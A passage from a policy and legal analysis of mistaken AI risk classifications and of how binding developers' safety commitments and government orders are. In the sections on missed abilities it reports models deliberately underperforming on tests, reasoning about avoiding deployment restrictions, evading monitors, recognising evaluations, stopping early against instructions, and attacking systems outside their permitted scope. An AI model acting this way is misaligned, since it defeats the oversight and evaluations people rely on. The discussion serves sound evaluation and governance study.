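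The trial weakens the inference that a model with a high score on written questions would really help a beginner. But a party that agreed to a proxy has weak grounds for undoing the agreement when the proxy turns out to track the risk only loosely. Both sides knew that a quiz score or a computation figure was a stand-in, and they accepted it because it was easy to measure. Better evidence is a good reason to use a different measure for the next model.

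### Wrong comparisons

A classification based on marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, four novices with AI completed the core steps of making a virus, but novices in the internet group did so about as often without AI. If the trial had included only the AI group, its result would have sounded alarming.

Even a comparison with the right models can mislead. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes tests by Irregular, an AI security company. The new model solved 86% of its simulated network attacks and 72% of its challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not classed as High in cybersecurity, solved 100% and 80%. Irregular ran GPT-5.2 Thinking with different software around it, which may explain some of the gap, so the new model's lower scores don't show that it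 added no danger. A developer citing these results to argue for a lower classification would need to rerun the tests on both models with the same setup.

Whether a classification was wrong from the start also depends on when an equally capable rival became available. If the parties overlooked one that was already on sale when they signed, their premise that no such rival was available was already false, but if the rival appeared a month later, the premise was true at signing and no longer holds. The models Anthropic used for comparison in June were already available, so if its tests were right, the government was already wrong when it issued the order.

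### Results overtaken by events

Developers release new models faster than researchers can carefully study the old ones. During the eight-week biology trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers had to add both partway through. They published their results in February 2026 and warned against using them to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

A test can also become less reliable over time, because models may have seen its problems or answers in training, which is called contamination. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously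 unknown flaws.

When a classification was correct at signing but has since become outdated, neither party has much reason to demand that the other compensate it for the past. The developer may ask for lighter duties in future, or the authority for heavier ones, but surprise is a weak reason for either request if the change was predictable. When OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity, it also wrote that it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. An authority that relied on this classification could hardly claim that it had not been warned.

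### False or incomplete information

An outside tester often depends on the developer for the facts. For its evaluation of Sol, METR used model access, questionnaire answers, benchmark scores and incident reports, all supplied by OpenAI. The benchmark scores were part of the reason METR did not consider Sol far beyond its rivals. Nothing suggests the scores were wrong, but if they had been, METR could have reached a false conclusion even if it did everything properly. METR was open about this dependence. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR made no changes to its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

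The information behind a risk classification can be wrong because of an honest mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gave incorrect scores on a health benchmark because staff had misconfigured the test. The company corrected the scores on 22 September. They did not affect Astra's risk category, but a similar mistake in a cybersecurity test could have put the model in the wrong one.

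Whether a party lied or made a mistake, the party that received the bad information should be able to reopen the agreement, and the party that supplied it should not be able to use it to get out of the agreement. The difference does affect how far anyone should trust the supplier's next report. Governments can also withhold information, as Anthropic complained in June, and a developer then cannot check the premise it is supposed to act on.

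### Abilities that tests miss

Under-classification often starts with *under-elicitation*, the failure to draw out an ability that the model has. Refusals are a common cause. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which made it look weaker than it was. OpenAI counts such responses as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This guards against under-classification but causes some over-classification, because a model may refuse a question it could not have answered.

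A model may also fail a test because it stops too soon. Irregular allowed GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns on each challenge, but the model often stopped early or responded with a request for hints, against its instructions. Irregular's staff restarted it each time, but a tester who didn't would have recorded a failure.

A pass-or-fail score can also hide how close a model came to passing. In one of OpenAI's practice networks, the model had to find and attack a modified program. Earlier models succeeded only when staff gave them certain memory addresses, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without help. The earlier models would have scored zero without those addresses, but a moderately skilled attacker might have been able to supply them.

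People who use a model badly can fail to draw out its full capabilities. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Better training might have helped them, but using AI more would not have been enough, since the participants who used it most were no more successful at growing cells.

A classification can also be wrong because the model realises it is being tested and behaves accordingly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed such awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for the work and concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way about the model's aims.

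OpenAI tried to get around this by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and letting Astra write the next step. Astra still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. It had about half as many serious misbehaviour flags as Sol, 34 against 73. This gap was slightly larger when OpenAI looked only at cases where neither model had expressed awareness, which suggests that Astra did not behave better just because it thought it was being tested. This evidence is limited because OpenAI could count awareness only when the models put it into words.

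A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for premises about how it will behave, but it can also distort measurements of ability. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Such underperformance can directly lead to a model's risk being classified too low. OpenAI later found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without setting off the monitors meant to catch it.

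A risk classification can also be too high. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack external software projects in 60 of 499 runs where the rules did not mention internet access. With an explicit ban, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the exercise might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result overstates the danger. But the Institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. The Institute was still investigating.

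METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, since OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This position is reasonable, but it means that no behavioural test result would clearly reassure METR. METR says that solving this problem would require giving outsiders deep access to a developer's internal systems.

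### Precautionary classification

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence for that rating. If later tests had shown that the model was less dangerous, would the original decision have been wrong?

OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently. It chose one "canary" test for each skill. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High classification, partly because its practice networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It solved 12 of the 15 practice networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted a network as solved if the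 model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

Irregular also ran GPT-5.3-Codex on a harder test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. The model did not complete any of the scenarios, which is evidence against the High classification. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as a conservative posture that canary tests can trigger. OpenAI published the test result in its system card and kept the classification.

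OpenAI could do both consistently because its system card claimed only that it could not rule out High ability. Its chief executive, Altman, was less careful when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). A convincing test showing that the model fell short would refute his statement, but the system card's would still be true, because OpenAI could not rule out the ability on the evidence it had in February.

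A developer that says "we cannot rule it out" can arguably never be wrong, because the statement is true of almost any capable model. The canary tests weaken this objection, because they had excluded earlier models. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be High. But on CVE-Bench, the test it uses for consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. The improvement on the practice networks was much clearer, but if the CVE-Bench threshold lay between those two scores, GPT-5.2-Codex was only narrowly excluded.

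A precautionary decision can still be wrong given the evidence available at the time. OpenAI's staff might have misscored a canary test or overlooked evidence that already ruled the ability out. A reassuring test that arrives later removes the reason to continue the precaution, but it doesn't make the earlier decision a mistake. The safeguards should then end, and nobody owes the developer anything for the time it spent under them.

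A precautionary classification can also restrict or delay the use of a model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company's monitors sent suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, though OpenAI expected this to affect only a very small share of use. Astra's precautionary classification was more disruptive because it delayed both the model's training and its release. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

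On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the classification it had given Astra as a precaution, after experts had set the model to work on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both, and combined those in the browser into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when somebody opened a file. OpenAI has not publicly resolved the classification of GPT-5.3-Codex, its February model, which it still described on 1 September as one it had "treated as" High. An agreement that rests on a precautionary classification should therefore specify what evidence would end that classification. Otherwise, the developer may remain bound by requirements based on a doubt that nobody is trying to resolve.

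### Refuted, or only less certain

When a party wants to undo a commitment, the new evidence it cites has often made the premise less likely without refuting it, though the party will usually say the premise has been refuted. Stating the premise as a specific claim, with a number where possible, makes it easier to check whether the new result rules it out, given the margin of error. If the result doesn't rule it out, the premise is only less certain. The new test must concern the same model, the same kind of user and the same scoring rule, or it does not address the premise.

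Suppose an agreement assumed that the AI models of mid-2025 would double a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. That premise could still be true, because the plausible range from the biology trial extends to 2.62 times. If the agreement had assumed a fivefold increase, the trial would have refuted it, at least for users with as much training as the participants.

A premise that a model cannot do something is much easier to refute than a premise that it can, because one genuine success is enough. Astra's browser attack would have disproved any claim that the model could not break into a hardened browser. Refuting a premise that a model can do something takes a series of failures, and the testers must have given the model good tools and a real reason to try.

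In the invented case from the start, the company's model broke into 26 of 40 undefended practice networks. Suppose the agreement's premise was that it could break into at least a quarter of ordinary, defended ones. The company now tests the model on five defended networks, and it fails on all of them. A model with a true success rate of 45% would still fail five times in a row about one time in twenty, so this result makes the premise less certain but doesn't disprove it. If the model fails on 40 out of 40 defended networks, the same calculation puts the highest plausible success rate at about 7%. Provided that the networks are realistic and the testers elicited the model properly, the premise is false, and the company can no longer claim that it can't rule the ability out.

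## How binding the existing commitments are

A developer that has proved its model harmless may still have to keep its filter running, depending on what it signed and with whom. In late 2026, developers' commitments ranged from a one-page statement with no enforcement mechanism to undertakings that state officials could enforce in court. Most restrict the developer more than the authority, and very few include a rule for what happens if a technical premise turns out to be wrong.

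### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies were already doing or had already promised some of this, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

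Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It could hardly be more than that, because it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to develop the standards in regular meetings among themselves. Under these terms, a company could do very little and still not be clearly in breach.

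A breach might still carry legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told customers that an independent auditor checked its models but never hired one, the FTC could plausibly treat the claim as deceptive. That would punish the false claim, but to make the company hire an auditor, the FTC would have to go further, for instance through a consent order (a settlement that has the force of an order). Complying with the Accord also carries some legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

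According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The reported terms include no penalty for missing a deadline.

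A wrong risk classification matters little under the Accord because its controls apply whatever category a model falls into. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies as committing to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies". This wording doesn't release a developer that learns its model was never dangerous, but the developer has lost little by hiring an auditor.

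The 3 December statement contained one technical premise, which was the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The task force and the companies repeated that assessment. Nobody made the dates conditional on it, so they will not change if it proves wrong.

### Testing agreements

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), agreeing to give it access to major new models before and after release. In Britain, leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute relies on that agreement, since no British statute lets it demand a model.

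These agreements are stronger than the Accord mainly because the other party notices when a developer stops complying. A developer that withheld a model would lose free expert testing and would probably face awkward questions. In the United States, those questions might come from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and also imposed the controls on Fable 5. Neither institute could use the agreement alone to force a developer to hand over the model.

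Testers with this access may discover that a classification is wrong, but the result may never become public. Days after Trump signed an executive order on AI in June, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant who criticises the order (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). If CAISI now finds that officials have over-classified a model, the developer's customers may never hear of it.

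American rules could also limit British access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown whether the administration's framework for reviewing models stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The UK institute tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before its November release, so any such restriction evidently has exceptions or does not cover every model.

### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

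Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 shutdown. An executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself oblige a company to do anything. The order, which the AI policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the capability threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting other officials. Because the process measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

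The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

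A developer that refuses to take part does not violate the order. By its terms, this section of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. So a developer that cooperates and then finds the NSA using its model in ways the framework forbids could not sue under the order. The president can amend or revoke the order at any time.

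A developer may ask for a designation, but the text contains no procedure for contesting one or removing it when the evidence changes. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not see the technical basis for the decision. De Mooy argues that nobody can meaningfully challenge a determination they do not understand. She wants developers to receive a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, redacted only where security requires it, and to have the right to appeal to a different government authority.

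The framework itself may contain a reopening clause or provide for a longer review, but outsiders cannot tell whether the companies that joined agreed to either. The administration finalised the framework in early August, and an official confirmed this to CBS News but would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter urging Trump to release it. According to Conner, it was still unpublished on 13 October, and it was unclear which models it covered or who had access to it.

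Officials have a reason to keep cyber tests secret, since publishing one would help developers train for it and might show attackers where to look. But a threshold can be public while the test stays classified. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have worked this way for decades, for example with published key lengths at which encryption controls apply. If the threshold were public, a developer could at least predict whether its model would be covered, and could argue that officials had misapplied the threshold.

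### The June letters

The Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic have much more force than the order. The three commitments that Anthropic made before Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June are best understood as conditions on a control that the government can reimpose.

The consequences of a breach depend on which letter a developer defies. Ignoring a licence requirement, such as the one in the 12 June letter, violates export-control law, which carries civil penalties and, for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Breaking one of the three commitments of 30 June carries no penalty of its own, but the department would reconsider the withdrawal. For a company that had just lost its two best models for over two weeks, that threat is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine.

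Lutnick's right to reconsider "should circumstances change" probably doesn't cover a premise that was false from the beginning, because only the officials' understanding of the model has changed. That limit matters little to the government, which can issue another letter. If CAISI concluded that the Amazon bypass never mattered, Anthropic could do little more than stop complying and hope officials agreed with its reasons.

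In early August, according to Spencer Fane, five Democratic senators asked senior officials which general standards determine whether a model poses a security risk serious enough to restrict, and which legal powers the administration meant to use. They wanted a written, unclassified answer within 30 days. Developers would at least have learned from a published answer which technical premises matter to the department.

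### The EU Code of Practice

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with those duties, while other companies must show this in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

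The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act directly and the Code only indirectly. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that ignores the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office already has its written account of what it considered good practice. A developer that withdraws from the Code still has its duties under the Act. Developers write and revise their own safety frameworks under the Code, but no developer can change the Code alone.

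The Code also covers cases where the premises of a risk assessment turn out to be wrong. Before releasing a model, a signatory to the safety chapter gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it later has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. A developer that finds a serious flaw in its own tests therefore has to report it without waiting for the regulator to ask. This duty mainly applies when a developer has classified the risk too low. A developer that discovers it was too cautious can revise its assessment, but has to persuade the AI Office that the new one is sound.

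### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI made its most binding commitments in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charitable assets. Either could have sued to stop the change. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

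In return, OpenAI agreed that its non-profit foundation would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, who must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also promised advance notice of significant governance changes.

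That power over releases is an unusually good remedy for under-classification, because if OpenAI's staff place a model below High and the committee distrusts the tests, the committee can stop the release without first proving the classification wrong. But the committee's members sit on the foundation's board, and most of the foundation's directors have also sat on the company's board. An attorney general can insist that the committee has its powers but would find it much harder to make the committee use them well.

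The undertakings are hard to leave because OpenAI gave them in exchange for its restructuring, which it already has. If it withdrew them and kept the restructuring, it would invite a lawsuit in which a judge could order it to comply. The undertakings also concern who decides about safety, so they would make just as much sense if all of OpenAI's current risk classifications were wrong.

### Why the authority stays free

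In most of these arrangements, the developer gives up some freedom but the authority gives up almost none. This is partly because of bargaining strength and partly because of a legal rule that public authorities generally cannot make binding promises that limit how they use their powers in the future.

In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the US Supreme Court applied the rule that no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. Mississippi had sold a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery, then banned lotteries. The company argued that the charter was a contract, but the Court held that anyone who buys such a charter takes the risk that the state will revoke it. British courts have also long held that a public body cannot contract not to use powers Parliament gave it for the public good.

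The rule makes sense for AI because officials hold the power to restrict a model on behalf of people who were not at the negotiation. If Lutnick had promised on 30 June never to restrict Fable 5 again, and somebody had found a universal bypass in August, the promise would have protected the company while leaving everyone the model could harm at risk.

The rule has limits. A government that changes course may sometimes owe compensation, even when it is allowed to do so. An authority can also bind itself on procedure, by promising notice, written reasons or a review on a fixed date. American agencies generally have to follow their own published regulations until they change them. The August framework, which is unpublished, is unlikely to give a developer even that much protection.

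De Mooy's proposals fit within these limits. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. If officials wanted to restrict it after that, they would have to invoke a defined legal power and state their grounds. The government would keep every power it has now, but it could no longer delay a model indefinitely by failing to decide.

### A developer that relied on an assurance

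Suppose an official writes to the company in the invented case, "We have reviewed your filter and will not block the release." The company releases its model, signs up customers and rents computing power for them. Three weeks later the authority decides the filter is too weak and orders the model off the market.

An English court faced a similar problem in the case of a Swedish ship, the *Amphitrite*. During the First World War, her owners asked the British legation in Stockholm whether she would be free to leave Britain again if she arrived with an approved cargo. The legation said she would, but when she arrived with the cargo, the government refused to let her go. Her owners sued and lost in 1921. The judge held that a government cannot use a contract to hamper its freedom of action in matters that concern the welfare of the state. He also thought the assurance merely expressed what the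 government intended at the time, and a lawyer for the authority would surely say the same of the official's letter.

English law has since given more protection to people who rely on official promises. In the *Coughlan* case (1999), the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could live in a particular home for the rest of her life. The authority had made a clear promise to a few people and wanted to break it largely to save money. The AI company could show an equally clear promise, but the regulator would cite security, and judges usually defer to officials on security.

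An American developer would usually argue that the agency had failed to consider how the developer had relied on its earlier position. This argument helped in 2020, when the Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to end DACA, a programme that shields some immigrants from deportation. The Court ruled that way partly because officials had not considered how people had come to depend on the programme, though the government could still end it with better reasons. But that lawsuit relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has largely exempted export controls from that statute. A developer facing an order like Lutnick's would have to make arguments that are much harder to win, such as that the order violated the Constitution.

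So the company would probably fail to get its model back on sale, at least in the United States. Anthropic may have been in this position in June, if the government did approve Fable 5's release as Reuters' source claimed. Nobody has published the wording of any approval, so it is unclear whether officials made a promise or simply raised no objection.

If the company promised to run its filter in exchange for the authority's assurance, it seems unfair to hold the company to that promise after the authority has abandoned the assurance. But the promise may still bind the company for other reasons, for instance because the company wrote it into its EU safety framework or advertised it to customers. A developer that wants both commitments to end together has to write that into the agreement at the start.

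### Whether "voluntary" is the right word

The administration describes its arrangements with developers as cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. After the Accord, White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

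The administration has real evidence that the commitments are voluntary. The order's text makes participation voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that when Trump signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI each called it an important step, and Google responded similarly. On this view, the Fable 5 controls were a separate matter because the government used an existing security power after a company refused to fix a problem. The Accord also looks voluntary. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the same White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though nobody has reported whether they were asked to.

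Critics judge how binding the commitments are by what would happen to a developer that refused. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the August framework voluntary "in name only". De Mooy thinks developers complied because they calculated that resisting would be worse for them. Within days of the Fable 5 shutdown, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the shutdown might preview how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

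On 26 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured it to do so. No one has reported that OpenAI received an export-control letter, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best models in an afternoon.

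The government's pressure over the release of two models in June came from export-control law, which has a statute behind it. The order leaves that law untouched because it preserves every power that agencies already hold. Some criticism wrongly attributes the pressure to the order itself. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writes that the government used the order's "voluntary" system within weeks to shape the two releases, but that system barely existed in June because agencies did not finish the framework until August. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

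Each side can therefore be right about the document it has in mind. "Voluntary" is accurate for Executive Order 14409 as written and probably for the Accord. It is a poor description of the commitments Anthropic made in June, when the alternative was for its two best models to stay under export controls. Whether the August framework is voluntary depends on whether officials would respond to a refusal with another letter, which the administration has not publicly ruled out.

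The label also affects what a developer can say if the premise later fails. A company that signed freely because it believed the government's tests can say it was misled or mistaken, but Anthropic cannot easily say so because it disputed the premise from the start and made its commitments anyway. If an evaluation eventually proves Anthropic right, its complaint will be that the government pressed it into an agreement, and the evaluation will show the pressure was unjustified.

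The table is ordered by legal force, but ordering it by practical force would give a slightly different result. A developer with a model on sale probably fears a letter from the Commerce Department more than anything else in the table.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Cost of a breach | Who may change it | Provision for a mistaken premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nobody directly; perhaps the FTC if public claims are false | Embarrassment, possible FTC action | The signatories; no set procedure | None, and little need for one |
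| CAISI and UK testing agreements | Nobody in court | Lost testing and goodwill | The parties | Testing can reveal the mistake |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Nobody, on the order's text | None stated | The president; the agencies, for the framework | None in the order; framework unpublished |
| June 2026 Commerce letters | Commerce Department | Return of the controls; penalties for defying them | Commerce Department alone | "Should circumstances change", undefined |
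| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, through the AI Act | Fines if the Act is also breached | EU process for the Code; developer for its own framework | Developer must update its risk report |
| OpenAI's 2025 undertakings | Delaware and California attorneys general | Lawsuit and court orders | OpenAI only with the states' acquiescence | Committee can halt a release despite a low classification |

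## Mistake and changed circumstances in general law

Few AI developers' commitments include a reopening clause, which states who may review the agreement, when, and on what evidence. Without one, a party that wants to change a commitment because a technical premise has failed must rely on general legal doctrines, which judges and diplomats developed for disputes over other subjects, such as cattle and dams. These doctrines rarely release a party merely because the science has improved. They also apply to few AI commitments, because most are not contracts, treaties or court orders.

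### Shared mistakes in contract law

American courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law that is not legislation. Under section 152, a party can get out of a contract for mutual mistake if both parties held a false belief when they made it, the belief concerned a basic assumption of the deal, and the mistake materially affected what each side was to give and receive. The party must also show that it does not bear the risk of the mistake.

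In an 1887 case, a Michigan breeder had agreed to sell a cow for about $80, as beef, because he and the buyer believed she was barren. She turned out to be pregnant and worth roughly ten times as much, and the state's highest court let him call off the sale.

Suppose the company in the invented case signs a contract to run its filter for three years, and the authority agrees in exchange not to block the release. Both believe the model can break into an ordinary company's network, but it never could. The company can probably show a shared mistake about a basic assumption, since the filter is expensive and protects almost nobody. It could not show this if both had wrongly believed that criminals would adopt the model within a year, because that is a prediction, and the law of mistake covers only beliefs about facts at the time of signing.

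Winning might not help the company much. A party that avoids a contract for mistake generally has to give up the whole contract, so the company could switch off its filter but would lose the authority's promise not to block the release. It would then have to persuade the authority that the model is harmless, which it could have tried without going to court.

The company's main difficulty is who bears the risk. Under section 154, a party bears it if the agreement says so or a court finds that reasonable. In 1982, the Michigan court applied this rule to a couple who had bought an apartment building shortly before raw sewage began seeping out of the ground. Neither side had known that the septic system was defective, but the buyers had agreed to take the property in its present condition, so the court left them with the loss.

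A party also bears the risk if it knew when it made the contract that its knowledge of the relevant facts was limited, but treated that knowledge as sufficient. Page explains in *The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise, that parties who know a fact is doubtful and make a contract anyway are each taking a chance on it.

### Why recorded uncertainty makes a mistake harder to plead

This rule matters a great deal for AI because careful testers describe the limits of their evaluations. Suppose the agreement in the invented case includes the sentence "The practice networks had no defenders, so these results may overstate the danger to ordinary companies." If the company later complains that the results overstated the danger, the authority can reply that the company knew of that possibility when it signed. An agreement that records the uncertainty of an evaluation is therefore harder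 to escape on grounds of mistake than one that states the same premise as fact. The authority has the same problem if it accepts a low classification along with a warning that the testers may have missed some abilities.

Mistake is even harder to argue when the classification was precautionary, because a later reassuring test result does not show that the parties were wrong to have doubts when they signed.

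Careless parties can do better than careful ones. Under section 157, a party that failed to discover the facts can still qualify for relief if it acted in good faith and in line with reasonable standards of fair dealing. A company that ran poor tests and sincerely believed the results might therefore escape its contract, while one whose testers noticed and recorded the weakness might not.

This gives lawyers a reason to leave caveats out of agreements, though not a very strong one. The rule depends on what a party knew, and a court can find evidence of that in a system card or an internal email. A caveat also counts against a party only if the party's mistake was about the facts the caveat covers. For example, the sentence about undefended networks would not prevent the company from pleading that the scoring software had counted failed attacks as successes.

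The parties would do better to record the uncertainty and state what happens if the doubt proves justified, since section 154 lets them allocate the risk. For example, the contract could end the duty to run the filter if the model fails on forty realistic, defended networks.

Mutual mistake applies only to contracts, so it does not cover the White House Accord, Executive Order 14409 or the EU Code of Practice. Most of the agreements that give government testers access to models are probably not contracts either. The Commerce Department's June letters are government decisions with conditions attached. Even if a court treated them as a bargain, Anthropic could not plead a shared mistake, because it never believed the government's premise. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general looks more like a contract, but it concerns who decides about safety, so a wrong risk classification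 would not undermine its basic assumption. The doctrine would be more useful in a contract where an agency buys access to a model and the developer promises particular safeguards.

### Never true, or no longer true

The law distinguishes between a premise that was already false at signing, which is a mistake, and one that was true at signing but later failed. English courts dealt with both situations after officials called off King Edward VII's coronation procession in June 1902 because he was ill. Four days before the announcement, one man had rented rooms overlooking the route. The court excused him from paying the balance of the rent, but he did not get his deposit back. Another man agreed to pay £100 for a room about an hour after the king's doctors had decided to operate, but neither party knew this. He recovered the full £100 because his contract had rested on a mistake from the start.

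A developer whose model was never dangerous made its commitments under a mistake, whereas one whose model was dangerous until companies repaired their networks faces changed circumstances.

Courts are also reluctant to excuse a party because of a change it could have expected and provided for in the contract. A developer would therefore struggle to be excused because a rival released an equally capable model, since this happens every few months in AI. Like mutual mistake, this is a rule of contract law, so it applies only to AI instruments that are contracts.

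### Error and change in treaty law

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) has separate articles for the two situations.

| | Error (Article 48) | Fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62) |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A state assumed a fact that was false when it concluded the treaty | Circumstances that existed at that time later changed |
| How much it must matter | The fact was an essential basis of the state's consent | The circumstances were an essential basis of consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed |
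| What defeats the claim | The state contributed to the error, or had notice of a possible error | The parties foresaw the change, or the state caused it by its own breach; boundary treaties are also exempt |
| Result if the claim succeeds | The state's consent is invalid, and the parties restore the earlier position as far as possible | The state may withdraw, or end or suspend the treaty, but rights already acquired remain |

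The exception for notice in Article 48 works much like the contract rule about limited knowledge. A state that signs after reading an evaluation full of caveats has had notice of a possible error. A state must also act promptly, because under Article 45 it loses a claim of error or changed circumstances if it learns the facts and then accepts, expressly or by its conduct, that the treaty remains in force.

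Treaty law is more flexible than contract law in one way that would be useful for AI. Under Article 44, a state whose complaint concerns only certain clauses can challenge those alone if they are separable, if they were not essential to the other party's consent, and if continuing with the rest would not be unjust. If two governments agreed to require filters and to inspect each other's models, and the filter clause turned out to rest on a false premise, one of them might escape that clause but still have to allow inspections.

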